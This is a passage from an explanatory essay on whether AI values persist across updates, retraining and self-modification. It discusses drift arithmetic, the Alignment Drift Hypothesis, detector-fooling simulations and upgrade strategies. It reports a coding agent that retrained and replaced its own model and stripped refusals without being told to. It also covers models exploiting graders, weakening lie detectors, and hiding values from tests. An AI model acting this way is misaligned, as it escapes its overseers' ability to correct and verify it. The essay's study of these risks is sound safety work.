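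Nobody has measured p or q for the values of an advanced system, and real values are rarely kept or lost completely. The formulas are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

The chance that a model's values survive many updates depends on whether failures are independent. If each update has an independent 1% chance of damaging them, the chance of surviving 100 updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Suppose instead that a developer thinks it equally likely that the update method never damages values and that it does so in 2% of updates. The average failure rate is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 updates rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.57. When failures share a cause, they tend to cluster in some series of updates and leave others untouched. A good record is then evidence about the method. After 100 updates without a failure, the developer could raise the probability that the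 method is sound from 50% to 88%, provided that any failure would have been visible.

Tests that share blind spots give less protection than independent ones. Two independent tests that each catch 90% of failures together miss only 1%. If each update has a 99% chance of preserving the system's values, adding the second test raises the chance that those values survive 100 updates from 90% to 99%. If both tests miss the same failures, the second adds nothing.

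Tests can miss gradual drift even when they work as designed. Suppose a system asks before deleting a file 90% of the time, each update lowers this rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the tests can detect only drops of 2 points or more. After 100 updates the rate is 70%, but comparing each version with the previous one never reveals the decline. Comparing each version with the original reveals it at the tenth update. If changes of the same size went up or down at random, the typical total after 100 updates would be only about 2 points. To catch steady drift, developers should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

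Errors need not accumulate across updates if something corrects them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes the aim as a process that moves any roughly aligned system towards full alignment. If each update damages good values with probability 0.01 and repairs damaged ones with probability 0.09, the chance that the values are good settles at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90, over many updates. Without repair, it would be below 0.0001 after 1,000 updates. Regular retraining on examples of the intended behaviour is a modest form of repair, but it works only while developers, or the system itself, can recognise that behaviour.

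### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues examine a more pessimistic possibility, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment. The hypothesis does not cover developers who keep improving their measures.

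The reasoning is that few of a network's possible states are aligned, so random changes tend to move it away from them. Tests filter out only the misaligned systems they can detect, so undetected misalignment builds up. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model trained for too long against a fixed automatic grader learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues raise a strong objection themselves. A system that is misaligned and also hides it well is in a rare state too, so random change has no obvious reason to lead there. The hypothesis therefore needs three further claims:

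- Hidden misalignment takes up far more of the space of possible weights than alignment does.
- A path of low training loss connects the two, so that training does not block the way.
- After many training steps, a network is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

They know of no experiments that test these claims.

They also built two simple simulations. One has a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step. Only some can hide their misalignment. Tests remove the misaligned agents that cannot hide, and new aligned agents replace them, with traits drawn from the current population. Agents that drift quickly soon disappear, so drift slows. Alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the loss between steps 10 and 20 is about the same as between steps 20 and 40. The total loss depends heavily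 on how many slow-drifting agents there are at the start.

The other simulation trains a model with four adjustable numbers, including the model's alignment and the bias of a detector that measures alignment. The loss rewards a good detector reading and occasionally penalises alignment slightly. Whenever the detector detects a problem, training improves alignment a little but also increases the detector's bias a little. If the model is 80% aligned and the bias adds 10 points, the detector reads 90%. As the bias grows, misalignment can build up without affecting the reading. Alignment falls to zero unless fooling the detector also makes the model worse at its work.

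This suggests keeping some tests out of training. The protection is only partial, because rejecting every version that fails a test is still a form of selection, as in the population of agents.

Evidence from real systems is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, and Clymer and colleagues cite work in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training to be harmless or honest, and its written reasoning still appears mostly benign. The misalignment seen so far tends to look like a character from the pretraining data or a habit that training rewarded, rather than a hidden goal reached by chance. The reader who doubted that current models' decent behaviour is a finished product also argued that damaging a model's fine-tuning would most naturally return it to its pretrained behaviour. In current models, that reader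 expected this to cause some incoherent bad behaviour, but not misaligned goals.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false or will cause no practical problem, because drift may be slow and detection methods can improve. They do not rule it out for more capable systems, which may get better at hiding misalignment and undergo many more changes.

### The case for a new system

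Retraining from scratch lets developers leave out faults that have built up in the old weights. They can remove harmful documents from the data and correct tasks that rewarded cheating. Starting from new random weights also removes any hidden fragility of the kind Bakman and colleagues built, unless the new training creates it again. Faults in the training recipe or in reused machine-written data can return, so retraining works best when developers know where a fault came from.

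The old system can help judge the new one. It could answer the same dilemmas, search the new system's behaviour for unwelcome differences and examine far more cases than people could. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a much larger role, in which AI systems do almost all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors. However, the old system's judgement depends on its own values, so if it has a hidden preference, it might approve successors that share it.

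The main objection to retraining from scratch is that developers must instil and verify the values again. Two runs of the same recipe can behave differently in situations that the tests do not cover, and a new system has no track record from months of use. But an upgrade in place also needs verification, and if it adds major abilities, the old track record is little evidence of how the system will use them. Upgrading in place saves work mainly on the abilities that do not change, which are most of the system in a minor update but may be very little of it in a major one.

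OpenAI's Rerun shows that a rebuilt system can be more skilful than one upgraded many times, but not whether it would be more trustworthy.

### Mixed strategies

Developers do not have to choose one route for good. A cautious upgrade in place could combine several methods:

1. Save the current version, including its optimiser state, and keep the original version as a fixed reference.
2. Enlarge the network exactly and confirm that the outputs match before any training.
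3. Train in short stages, mixing in examples of the values to be preserved.
4. After each stage, compare the system with both saved versions, and test copies that have had a little further training.
5. Return to the last good version if the comparison shows damage.

The cause of any damage is easier to trace if developers check an exact enlargement before they resume training and then train in short stages, though each stage requires more testing.

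Rehearsal has the best experimental support, at least for refusals. Developers have to add it deliberately because, as Bach and colleagues note, research on continual learning has focused on preserving task skills rather than alignment. The examples also need to be updated as the system becomes more capable. A system that has practiced refusing to explain how to pick a lock may still hide a loss once it can run a company's accounts. For systems that learn during use, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a daily routine, based on work by Jackson and colleagues (2026), in which a model gets a small amount of character training before returning to service.

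Partial resets are harder to justify when values matter, because they rely on later training to rebuild what they damage. Even resetting only the least useful units, as continual backpropagation does, could erase a unit that matters only when somebody asks for something dangerous, because that unit may look useless during months of ordinary work. Developers could reduce this risk by including rare, value-relevant cases in the data they use to measure usefulness. Experiments on partial resets have measured skill, not values, so nobody knows how well this would work.

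Storing old versions of a system costs little compared with training it, and they make both slow drift and sudden damage easier to see. They are less useful as a standard for tasks they cannot do themselves. Restoring an old version discards what the system has learned since and cannot undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a message or deleting a file. If drift went unnoticed for 50 updates, the most recent copies will share it, so developers need to keep early versions as well as recent ones.

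Developers could also upgrade a system in place most of the time and occasionally retrain it from scratch. They would learn from the upgrades which data, tests and rehearsal examples work, and each retraining would remove faults carried in the old weights. They would keep the last upgraded version as a reference and as a fallback if the new system failed its tests.

### Where the evidence stops applying

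Almost all the relevant experiments trained networks by gradient descent, with people choosing the data. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person, might not learn this way. A system that stored new knowledge separately, or checked each change against everything it already knew, might forget much less than today's networks. It could also fail in ways that no current network does. The accumulation arithmetic would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how the system learns, but the probabilities in it could be very different.

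An advanced AI system might also understand its own weights. Today's networks store skills and values in the same weights, and nobody can reliably edit one without affecting the other. A system that could locate its values in its weights might protect them from accidental change, copy them exactly into a successor and prove that they were still there. The same knowledge would let it change its values deliberately or hide them from tests.

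The most important difference between an advanced AI system and an ordinary neural network is that the advanced system might choose its own updates. An agent that judges each possible change by its current values has a reason to reject changes that would weaken them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that formal results on goal preservation hold under particular conditions for idealised agents. It also warns that when a system revises the process by which it improves itself, developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old process. Researchers don't yet know how well such safeguards hold up over a long series of updates.

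Simple forms of self-modification already exist. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in 2026 in which a coding agent was given a routine maintenance task and, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself. The experiments also showed that training started by an agent can remove learned refusals.

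Other experiments let systems revise their written instructions rather than their weights. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through revision, including one run of more than 100 changes. The models differed greatly in when they stopped, with two Claude models declaring themselves finished in every run and GPT-4o in only 11%. The study measured the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the weights never changed, so it is weak evidence that values would survive deeper changes.

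When a system can revise its own values, they can also become more specific to its task. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under different sets of written values, which some could edit while working. The spread in average performance between the sets was three times as large when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. If broader values changed in the same way, a system could gradually replace general principles with rules for doing its job well.

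A system that enlarges itself may also become harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if self-edits can increase capacity without limit, a finite amount of correction may no longer generalise. Suppose a system's behaviour could follow any one of about 1,000 rules, and each yes-or-no correction rules out half of them. Ten corrections are enough to identify the right rule. If the system grows until it could follow any one of a million rules, the same ten corrections leave about 1,000 rules that fit them all.
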